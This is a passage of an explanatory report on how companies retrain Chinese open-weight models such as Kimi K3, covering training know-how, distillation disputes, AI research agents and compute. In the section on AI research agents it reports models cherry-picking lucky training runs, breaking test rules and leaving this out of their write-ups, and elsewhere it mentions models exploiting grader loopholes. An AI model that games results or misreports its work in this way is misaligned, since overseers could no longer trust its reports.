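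The public statements do not mention any training data or technical advice from Moonshot, so Cursor may well have had only the weights. But Cursor was a customer working with its supplier's approval. A foreign military, or a company that Moonshot refused to deal with, could still download K2.5 but could not count on a licence to sell the result. Fireworks, which did not create the model, sells some of the skill needed to train a trillion-parameter model in the United States, and hiring it does not technically depend on Moonshot's goodwill.

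### Tenet, a legal model made from Kimi K3

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, has much less experience of training models than Cursor. On 20 August 2026 it announced Tenet, its first retrained open-weight model, made from Kimi K3 with help from Fireworks. Harvey did no continued pretraining. It used reinforcement learning to train a LoRA adapter whose thin matrices had a shorter dimension of 64. For a square matrix of K3's internal width, an adapter of this size adds less than 2% as many entries as the matrix already has.

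The training used about 1,750 environments. Each contained a brief request like one a law firm partner might make, a set of client documents and a list of criteria that good work had to meet. The documents mixed relevant and marginal material, and the legal problems were spread over several files. The model searched the files and wrote a memo or contract, which another of Moonshot's models, K2.6, graded against the criteria. Harvey rewarded the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for perfect work and a slight preference for shorter documents. The algorithm compared eight attempts at each task.

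Harvey says this took about 150 B300 chips and two months, or roughly 220,000 chip-hours. Moonshot put K3's weights online on 27 July, 24 days before the announcement, so some of the two months must have come before the release. Harvey or Fireworks may have had K3 early, or the figure may include work on other models. If either company had early access, a release does not always give everyone the same file at the same time.

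Harvey's own test, the Legal Agent Benchmark, has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of practice. A model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion. Fireworks AI reports that K3 passed 10.8% of the tasks held back from training and Tenet passed 19.7%, at nearly the same cost per task ($5.62 and $5.92). On a companion test of contract work, K3 scored 9.3% and Tenet 11.3%, but that test has only 50 held-back tasks, so the difference amounts to one task and is too small to support a conclusion.

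Tenet also improved on tests it had not been trained for, although part of one gain came from the harness. On the corporate law portion of Mercor's APEX Agents test, Fireworks reports a rise from 58.8% to 74.0%. But Harvey reports that plain K3 scored 67.5% in Harvey's harness instead of Mercor's, so about nine of the fifteen points came from the harness and six or seven from training. On Redline Bench, a test of contract negotiation, the score rose from 49.3% to 55.5%. That gain is easier to attribute to training because Harvey used the test's standard setup.

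#### The 26.7% score for plain K3

The scores for K3 and Tenet on the Legal Agent Benchmark come from different setups. A guide to legal work from Kimi (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured unmodified K3 at 26.7%, the best result in that evaluation. Although this figure is higher than Tenet's, the retraining did not make K3 worse.

The 10.8% comes from Vals, another testing company, whose methods Harvey considers closer to its own. Artificial Analysis ran the model in a different harness, with few tools, and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade the work. Harvey says such results differ from its own because of the harness and the grader, but doesn't say how much each contributes.

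Small differences between setups look large because a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. A task has about 50 criteria on average. If a model met each one independently with the same probability p, it would pass the whole task with probability p⁵⁰. A pass rate of 10.8% would then require p to be about 95.6%, and 26.7% would require about 97.4%. So a grader that was lenient on fewer than two criteria in a hundred could account for the whole gap. Real criteria are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a case will fail several together, but the rule still magnifies small differences.

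Under the same assumptions, Tenet's improvement over K3, from 10.8% to 19.7%, requires p to rise by only about 1.2 percentage points. The near-doubling matters to a law firm, because one missing point can spoil a memo, but it overstates how much more able the model became. Some of the difference may not come from training, because Harvey added a small tool to the standard harness for Tenet and took K3's score from Vals. One tester would have to run both models in the same setup to find out.

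### Other products, and the traffic in the other direction

Harvey retrained other Chinese open-weight models for narrower jobs. One was checking a company's documents before a merger, where a single task can involve up to 80 million tokens. Harvey and the company Baseten put GLM-5.2 in a harness that let it hand parts of the documents to helper agents, and it met 46.1% of the criteria. After training on its own most thorough attempts, it met 60.1%. No unmodified model in an ordinary harness had met more than 43.8%. With another partner, Engram, Harvey trained a small Qwen model to remember the contents of a law firm's files, which more than halved the tokens it used in completed work.

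Two other software companies have taken an approach similar to Cursor's. Wu (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, writes that Cognition in the United States and Cosine in Britain each used large-scale reinforcement learning on Kimi models to make their main coding products. Wu gives no scores for either, so these cases don't show how well the approach works.

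In all these examples, American or British products were built on Chinese weights. Chinese developers were also still building on Meta's Llama in January 2025. When DeepSeek released R1 that month, it also published several smaller models, made by training two Llama models and several Qwen models on R1's outputs. The version based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better on a set of competition mathematics problems than the one based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. By then, a Chinese developer could find an equally good starting model in China, at least for this purpose.

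American companies have released open weights since then, including OpenAI's gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Chinese developers are free to train them. The prominent cases involve American companies training Chinese models, but Chinese companies may be training American ones without saying so. A company that retrains a model for its own use has no reason to announce it, and even Cursor didn't mention Kimi at first. The incentive has clearly changed, however. Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, which often gives American developers a reason to start from a foreign model that Chinese developers usually lack.

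### Better at one job or better in general

Almost all the improvements outsiders have shown with these models are in one kind of work. The published scores for Composer 2.5 are all for coding. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it takes only text as input, although K2.5 could handle images. Training did not necessarily damage the model's other abilities, but Cursor was not trying to improve them.

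Harvey did test for damage to the model's legal knowledge, and found no significant loss but not much gain either. On the hard questions of a test of professional reasoning in law and finance, Tenet scored 36.8% and K3 scored 36.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Harvey seems to have taught the model to work through a long case and produce a finished document, rather than to know more law. Its published tests give little evidence of how the training affected K3's mathematics or coding.

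K2.6, Moonshot's own successor to K2.5, improved on almost every test. Scores rose from 30.1% to 34.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and from 27.8% to 50.0% on Toolathlon, a test of using many software tools. They also rose from 87.1% to 92.7% on a February 2026 mathematics competition and from 84.2% to 87.4% on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. Moonshot made these measurements itself and had an incentive to choose tests that showed progress. Still, no outsider has published gains across a comparable range of tests by building on K2.5's weights. That may be because broad improvement is harder without the creator's data and methods, or because companies like Cursor and Harvey have no commercial reason to attempt it.

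The difference matters for the claim that a rival can improve a model about as well as its creator. Specialised retraining may be enough for a country that wants better programming tools or cheaper legal work, but a specialist is a poor substitute if the country wants the strongest general model. A specialist's lead in its own field also may not last. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that this general model scored 19.6% on the Legal Agent Benchmark, almost exactly Tenet's score, though the test setups may have differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

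Grok 4.7 also shows what Cursor did after Composer. Robinson had said in March that the company would do full pretraining in the future. When Composer 2.5 came out in May, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total computing power. The first joint model, Grok 4.5, followed on 8 July (date from Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August (Moon, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, 2026). By 30 November the product was called Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

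Cursor probably made the move partly to get a larger model. Retraining changes the values of a model's weights but normally not their number, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that its model was probably smaller than closed models of similar ability. To get a bigger one, Cursor had to either wait for someone to release it or pretrain its own. Pretraining also let Cursor choose a broader mixture of data from the start. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the mixture included science, mathematics and research papers as well as code, because the company wanted a model that was good at more than software.

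Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* says that the partners took a newly pretrained model and continued training it on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, which recorded how developers and agents work with code. Cursor carried over this data and its experience of large-scale reinforcement learning, neither of which had come from K2.5's weights. But Composer 2 and 2.5 had given it a product to sell and a trillion-parameter model to practise on while it lacked its own pretrained model of that quality. Open weights gave Cursor time, which may be worth more than the model itself in a fast-moving industry. In July Cursor also said that it would keep releasing models of Composer's size, so it may go on using other companies' weights for its cheaper products.

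## Training know-how that the weights do not contain

When Cursor downloaded K2.5, it had already trained two coding models and owned a large amount of programming data. A company without that experience or data would have had to learn a good deal that Moonshot already knew. An outsider can work out some of this knowledge through experiments and read some of it in technical reports, but the rest is harder to get.

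### What the weights reveal about the data

The finished weights are their starting values plus the sum of all the small changes made during training. Many different mixtures of training text could produce nearly the same sum, so nobody can simply work backwards from the weights to find out how much code, mathematics or Chinese text went in.

An outsider can test whether a model was trained on a particular text, for example by giving it the beginning and checking whether it produces the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on reinforcement learning, describes such a test using the problems in MATH-500, the mathematics benchmark that Ai2 used for its small models. Given 60% of each problem, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the set and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed 3.8%. Qwen was very probably trained on many of the problems. But the method works only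 for text the outsider already has, so it can't reveal the rest of the training data.

Official disclosures don't help much either. *Training Data Documentation*, from Inkling's maker Thinking Machines Lab, lists public data, data from partners and internally generated data. It describes the company's general practices, not any particular model, and its categories are too broad for anyone to rebuild a data mixture from them.

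When a creator trains its model on something new, it can mix in some of the original data to keep the model from forgetting what it knew. An outsider has to use other data instead. Cursor's experience suggests that this can work well enough, at least for a company that cares mainly about code.

### Long pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune

By a well-known rule of thumb, training a model to a given quality takes the least compute at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now use far more, because a small model trained for longer costs less to run than a large one. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that such long training can make a model harder to modify later.

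The researchers used OLMo-1B, an Ai2 model with published intermediate checkpoints, so they could fine-tune copies from different points in the same training run. They chose the best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, separately for each checkpoint. The base model kept improving through 3 trillion tokens of training. After fine-tuning on instruction-following data, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model responds to instructions, and about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Overall, it performed about as well as a fine-tuned checkpoint from halfway through the run.

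To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They added random noise of a fixed average size to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Early in pretraining, the models improved faster than they became fragile, so even the noisy copies got better with more training. Later, the fragility grew faster and the noisy copies got worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate followed the same pattern. Smaller adjustments to the weights did less damage but also limited what the models could learn.

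A creator that has this problem can go back to an earlier checkpoint, while an outsider usually has only the last one. The handicap is probably small for the largest released models. OLMo-1B showed the problem beyond about 2.5 trillion training tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, but the researchers did not see it in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, about 430 per parameter. K2.5 was trained on about 30 tokens per parameter, or about 950 counting only active parameters. If tokens per parameter is the right measure, small models with very long training, such as those for laptops and phones, are most at risk. The study tested only fine-tuning on examples, not reinforcement learning, on which Cursor and Harvey mainly relied.

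### Starting from a model that has already had post-training

One can see why the lack of a base model for K2.5 and K3 might cause trouble from how reinforcement learning works. In GRPO, an algorithm that DeepSeek published, the model makes several attempts at each task. Attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, then gets an "advantage":

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Post-training tends to make a model's attempts more alike. K3, for instance, always reasons before it answers. An outsider who wanted quick, direct answers would find few to reward among its attempts, and might first have to teach that style through examples.

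*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that the starting checkpoint matters. In one experiment, the researchers trained two checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo-2 on identical attempts with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. The experiment didn't compare a base model with a post-trained release, so we can't use it to estimate how large the handicap is for someone who downloads K2.5. Composer 2 is better evidence on that point, because Cursor started from a post-trained model and still made large gains. But Cursor wanted more of something K2.5 already did, which was working as a coding agent, and training a model out of its habits could be harder.

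### A recipe that works on one family of models

A published training method may also depend on the model its inventors tried it on. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. *Checking the Checkers* reports that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on the right answer. The gain from random rewards is surprising because good and bad attempts were equally likely to earn a reward, so the changes should have cancelled out. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse.

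Researchers have proposed three explanations. Shao's team pointed to clipping, a rule that keeps training stable by limiting how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a token at 85% would have to pass 100% to reach the limit, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already prefers. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing out code, a habit that happens to work well on mathematics problems.

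Others think the model was recalling problems it had seen in training. Most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. On a test set free of problems from the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. A third group argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the result, and that the result depends on how strong the model is to begin with, since some models outside the Qwen family also improve. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models, so the question is still open.

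*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt format, and that leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can change its starting score substantially. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from the model learning to format its answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* used a string of random tokens as the "question" and found that training with random rewards had sharply different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. The researchers suggest that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour by itself, and that some random updates then reinforce it.

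The results are partly encouraging for outsiders. Qwen's creator had put so much mathematical ability into the weights that people who knew nothing about its training data could get about three-quarters of the gain (21.4 of 29.1 points) with a reward that contained no information. But anyone who took the method to a Llama model would have wasted their computing power, and someone who saw only the MATH-500 score might have believed that a useless method worked. The creator knows what its model trained on and what it responded to before, whereas an outsider needs tests that are newer than the model and has to repeat experiments on each new family. Model families also differ in how their training goes wrong. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama 3.1 8B resisted learning to exploit loopholes in a grader even after researchers primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did not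 resist. A grader that is safe with one family may therefore need repairs before it is used with another.

### Training the next model

A rival can still improve the model it has downloaded, but training a successor from scratch requires other knowledge. Moonshot chose K2's architecture with the help of scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of many smaller training runs to predict how a larger one will turn out. The files released with the weights show the chosen architecture, but not the designs Moonshot rejected or how close the choice was. A rival that wants a model three times as large would need to know whether the same design is still best at that size.

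Settings that change during training are even harder to infer from the weights. Thinking Machines reported that tying weight decay (which pulls every weight slightly towards zero) to the square of the learning rate helped keep Inkling's weights stable, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Complete Guide to Thinking Machines Inkling*. An outsider could study the weights for a long time without discovering this rule, but anyone can use it now that the company has published it.

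### How know-how gets out

Companies publish a lot of their training know-how. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, trained K2 with Muon, an optimizer that the American researcher Keller Jordan and several colleagues introduced in 2024. An optimizer is the algorithm that works out how to change the weights after each batch. *Kimi K2* cites Moonshot's earlier experiments, in which Muon substantially outperformed AdamW, the usual choice, with the same computing power, model size and amount of data. Moonshot made Muon stable enough for a trillion-parameter model by limiting the size of certain weights, and published the modified version as MuonClip.

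DeepSeek's GRPO has spread even further. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) uses it as a standard post-training method for its AI system to beat.

People also take know-how with them when they change jobs. Mira Murati, for example, was OpenAI's chief technology officer before she founded Thinking Machines. Such moves are common within the United States and within China, but probably much less common between the two countries. China has also proposed controls on know-how. Technical reports can be read freely in both countries, although their authors choose what to leave out.

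### Inkling

Thinking Machines combined several of these channels in its first large model, Inkling. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion total parameters, 41 billion of them active, and the company pretrained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Inkling therefore uses Chinese know-how without containing any Chinese model's weights. Weijin Research's *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines borrowed the mixture-of-experts architecture from DeepSeek V3, which K2 also resembles. Thinking Machines also made its own changes. The machine learning writer Raschka notes short convolutions in every block, which combine information from neighbouring tokens, and an unusual way of representing the distance between tokens.

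Thinking Machines also began Inkling's post-training with supervised fine-tuning on data from several open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. This stage used only a small part of the computing power for post-training, according to Analytics Vidhya, and most of the rest went to reinforcement learning with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Inkling's average reward on reasoning tasks held back from training rose from 0.264 after the supervised stage to 0.356. The company did not report how Inkling would have performed without K2.5's data.

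A small amount of teacher data can still save a lot of work. Suppose a model succeeds in one of every thousand attempts and tries each task eight times. Its chance of solving a given task at least once is below 1%, so reinforcement learning usually has nothing to reward. If examples from a teacher raise the success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 57% (1 − 0.9⁸), and the student then improves mostly through its own practice. The alternative is to write the first examples by hand or collect them from people, which is slower and more expensive.

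By some measures, Inkling outperformed its teacher model, K2.5. In blind comparisons of web apps on Design Arena, Inkling scored 1257 and K2.5 scored 1185. If the site uses the usual Elo scale, Inkling would beat K2.5 about 60% of the time. Moonshot's newer K2.6 scored 1249, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored 1275. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model* reported that Inkling was the strongest American open-weight model at its release but trailed the best Chinese ones.

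The company caught up further in November with Inkling 2 Small, which has 17 billion active parameters, about a sixth as many as Kimi K3. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) lists six tests of coding and research, and the new model beat K3 on three and lost on three. It scored 25.4% against K3's 17.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, but 81.6% against 85.0% on Vibe Code Bench. Moonshot had already released the stronger K3.1 Pro by then. Even so, the company had needed some help from K2.5 with its first model, and it came close to K3 in coding less than four months after K3's July release. The company attributes the gain to improvements at every step of training, including more efficient pretraining. Borrowed know-how seems to have helped it get started, and it could then build up its own.

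### American complaints about distillation

Thinking Machines learned from the outputs of K2.5, a model that Moonshot had released openly. American laboratories complain that Chinese companies do something similar with closed models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) is the most detailed public accusation. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories.

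| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work and tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers that ran networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, payment and timing patterns and other account data, and that in Moonshot's case this data matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.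 Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

Moonshot denied the Trump administration's later accusation about K3. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages it collected contained some of them. That statement came before Anthropic's accusation and concerned a different company's models, so it doesn't answer the accusation.

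The two sides also disagree about what is wrong with distillation. Fortune (2026) treated the line between theft and standard industry practice as an open question, and Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". It objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms and the loss of safeguards in the resulting models. By this standard, Thinking Machines did nothing wrong, since it used models that were free to download. But if Moonshot did train K2.5 on Claude's answers, some of Claude's abilities may have reached Inkling through K2.5, and an American company's work would have returned to the United States through China.

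#### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The published evidence shows how much data the laboratories allegedly took and what they seemed to want it for, but not how much it improved their models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the data, which only the accused laboratories could do. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. It supports export controls on chips, and it argues in the same post that China's progress is not evidence against those controls.

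If each exchange with Moonshot contained 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, 3.4 million of them would come to 17 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the data for K2.5's continued pretraining. For post-training, however, 3.4 million examples of a strong agent at work is a lot. Thinking Machines used about nine times as many attempts in all of Inkling's reinforcement learning, and many of those must have failed. So distillation on this scale can't have supplied most of K2.5's knowledge, but it could plausibly have saved Moonshot months of work on agent skills.

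The case against DeepSeek looks weaker, at least by volume, because MiniMax's alleged total is nearly ninety times larger. But DeepSeek allegedly used Claude partly as a grader, and a good grader's scores can be more useful than the same number of sample answers because they help a model learn from its own attempts.

Distillation also transfers a model's abilities but not its creator's training methods. MiniMax allegedly switched to the newest Claude within a day, which suggests how useful a stronger teacher is, but a laboratory that relied on one would have to wait for the next release to make similar progress again. To build a model that surpasses its teacher, as Inkling did on some tests, a laboratory needs the know-how to run its own reinforcement learning.

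### Whether AI research agents will close the gap

If AI agents could do the research, a rival might not need the creator's know-how, because its agents could rediscover it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the best test of this so far. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a post-training technique that matched the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each got a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of chip time.

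Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but also made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements that broke the rules, 15% remained, and the method seemed to copy earlier ones that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, they played this down or left it out. An outsider who relied on such agents would need experts to check the work, but may have turned to agents because it lacked experts.

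Epoch AI also tested two models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra partially reconstructed the method and got the highest score of any model in the test, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Even when the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, it did not match the original result. So a published method was not enough for these agents to reproduce the result. People have done better with similar ideas. The SDPO paper appeared in January 2026, and by May Cursor was using a closely related method, training with hints, in Composer 2.5.

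The test covered a single invention and had a small budget. Harvey used more than 70 times as many chip-hours to make Tenet. Agents do much better when the goal is a number they can measure and they can run many experiments. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, an automated system generated ideas, tested them and built on the best ones. It found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the GRPO baseline. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports that a system from the start-up Intology, given huge amounts of computing power, beat the human baseline on PostTrainBench, a test of how well agents can post-train a model. Prime Intellect set agents to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The winning changes were refinements to the optimizer, and no run produced a fundamentally new method.

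Agents handle most of a downloader's first problems well. Finding a workable data mixture, learning rate or set of reward weights for an unfamiliar model mostly means trying many options and measuring the results. This part of the creator's advantage will probably shrink soon, and in places it may have already. The advantage from new methods for training a successor looks safer for now, although models are improving so fast that results from October could soon be out of date.

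Creators have agents too, and these can use the company's own code and records. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol needed only a brief prompt to choose training configurations and chips and run the post-training script for Luna. An OpenAI employee later gave context that made the achievement seem more modest, but it still depended on a script that outsiders don't have.

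The owner of a strong agent can also limit what others do with it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had introduced measures that make Claude less effective at frontier model development, such as work on pretraining pipelines and distributed training (quoted in AINews' *Anthropic Claude Fable 5*). Rivals can turn to open-weight agents, which no company can restrict in this way. In Thinking Machines' own comparison on PostTrainBench, the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash scored 36.8%, ahead of Inkling 2 Small at 31.9% and K3 at 31.5%. But agents that make up for missing know-how by running thousands of experiments need chips, so a rival short of chips would gain less from them than the creator does.

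## The computing power needed to run and retrain a released model

Kimi K3 is free to download, but very few people own a computer that can run it. AI chips work quickly only on weights in their own memory, so a large model needs enough chips to hold all its weights, even for a single user. Retraining the model or serving many customers takes many more chips.

### The memory K3 needs

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, or half a byte, they take up 1.4 terabytes. In theory, eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's B200, are enough to hold the parameters (1,400 ÷ 192 ≈ 7.3).

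In practice, eight B200 chips have slightly too little memory to run Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the model's files at 1,561 gigabytes, while eight B200s have 1,536. The files average more than 4 bits per number because the weights are published in a format called MXFP4, in which each block of 4-bit numbers also stores a shared scaling factor, and because some parts of the model use 16 bits per number. The chips also need memory for the conversations they are working on. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a popular open-source program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on a server with eight B300s, a newer chip with 288 gigabytes, and needs at least 16 B200s. Nvidia's guide to K3 lists a set-up with 32 of the older H200s, and a vLLM guide to running K3 on Huawei hardware uses four servers with 16 processors each.

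| Chip | Number for one copy of K3 | Total memory | Set-up published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 2.3 TB | vLLM |
| Nvidia B200 | 16 | 3.1 TB | vLLM |
| Nvidia H200 | 32 | 4.5 TB | Nvidia |
| Nvidia H100 | 32 | 2.6 TB | Hyperstack |
| Huawei Atlas A3 | 64 processors | 4.1 TB | vLLM |

Most of these are recommendations, not strict minimums. The H100 was not on vLLM's list of recommended chips, but Hyperstack got K3 running on 32 of them the day after the release, with the full million-token context. The 32 chips together cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. Many medium-sized companies could afford that, although one copy of the model can serve only a limited number of people.

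Full retraining takes far more memory. In a common set-up with the AdamW optimizer, the chips must hold each weight (2 bytes), its gradient (2 bytes), a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages based on earlier gradients (8 bytes in total). The gradient is the direction and size of the change to the weight that would improve the model's predictions. At 16 bytes per parameter, K3 needs 44.8 terabytes, or 234 chips with 192 gigabytes each. Processing the training text takes additional memory. Muon, the optimizer Moonshot used for K2, keeps only one running average, which would lower the total to about 34 terabytes and 175 chips.

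Training an adapter avoids most of this, because only the adapter needs gradients and running averages. K3's own weights take 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, which requires 30 chips, and the adapter adds little. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes an adapter for K3 that engineers trained by reinforcement learning in 12 hours on 64 of Nvidia's GB300s. K3 solved 13 of 30 competition mathematics problems before the training and 23 after it. But correct solutions longer than 4,096 tokens counted as failures, so part of the improvement may have come from K3 learning to write shorter answers. The run took 768 chip-hours, compared with roughly 220,000 for Harvey's legal model, Tenet.

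Smaller models also need less hardware. According to the vLLM guide, Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, needs one Huawei server, while K3 needs four of the same kind. A copy of Moonshot's deployment guide on Hugging Face describes running K2.6 on eight L20s, a modest chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, by keeping most of the experts in ordinary computer memory. This set-up produced only about 25 tokens per second with 48 simultaneous requests, which is too slow for a commercial service but usable for research. Among the smallest models, the largest Olmicro needs about 43 gigabytes of memory for full retraining, so one good chip is enough.

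### Serving users, retraining and running experiments

The American lead in computing power matters more for some uses of a released model than for others. It matters a great deal for serving the model to users, because the number of chips needed grows with the number of users. When LMSYS replayed real coding-agent sessions on eight GB300s, which are among the most advanced chips available, the chips handled 48 sessions at once. At that rate, a million simultaneous sessions would need about 167,000 GB300s.

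American companies such as OpenAI and Meta each use around a million chips or more to run their models for users, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Chinese companies have trouble matching this because export controls keep them from buying Nvidia's best chips and Chinese factories produce many faulty chips.

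Retraining, by contrast, takes a fixed number of chips for a few weeks or months, and a laboratory can buy, stockpile or rent them. The leading Chinese laboratories can do this. Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, according to InfoQ (2025). It has since trained K3, so it must have enough chips to retrain someone else's model. A smaller Chinese company would find it much harder to get a few hundred advanced chips.

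The American lead in computing power may matter most for the experiments that come before a final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that laboratories spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. It also estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. A laboratory with ten times as much computing power can try ten times as many data mixtures on a downloaded model. It can also test more ideas at full size, which helps because some methods bring larger gains in larger models.

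MiniMax and Zhipu also spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, although a laboratory that can copy from others might be expected to need fewer experiments. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for such a large disadvantage in computing power, because American laboratories can copy too. If a new method helps both sides equally, then "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap". Distillation is a partial exception, since it helps the laboratory that is behind more than the one in front. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes the gap several times smaller without closing it.

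Comparing whole countries is harder than comparing companies. The tenfold figure may exaggerate the national gap because it leaves out Alibaba, which has more chips than any other Chinese cloud company. But China makes fewer and weaker chips. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, says Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American plants can. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that Huawei's Ascend chips run models at about 60% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, which is no longer new.

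China can also import some chips legally. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing sales of chips like the H200 to Chinese buyers case by case. Even so, Epoch AI thought in April that the gap with the United States was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. All of these estimates put the United States well ahead, though none is an actual count of the chips in each country.

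### Why a Chinese release could help the United States more

Suppose two countries download the same model and have equally good engineers, but one has five times as many chips. That country can run five times as many copies and get roughly five times as much work done. This is the simplest reason to think that a Chinese release might help the United States more than it helps China. In Bostrom's terms, chips are a complementary asset, and the United States has more of them. The point becomes stronger as American and Chinese models become more alike. CEPA argues that they are now so close that whoever has the most computing power will very likely win the race.

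K3's launch fits this argument well. Scientific American reported that three days after unveiling the model, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of capacity. When the weights came out a week later, Google Cloud, DigitalOcean, RunPod and several other hosts, most of them American, immediately offered K3. Moonshot's own prices also suggest that it was short of chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so unlike R1, it was not a discount product. But Moonshot may simply have thought that a better model could command a higher price.

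Chan told Scientific American that releasing weights unlocks "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Chan meant this as an advantage for Moonshot, because its model reaches more people than the company could serve itself. But American companies own much of that capacity, so they and their customers benefit too.

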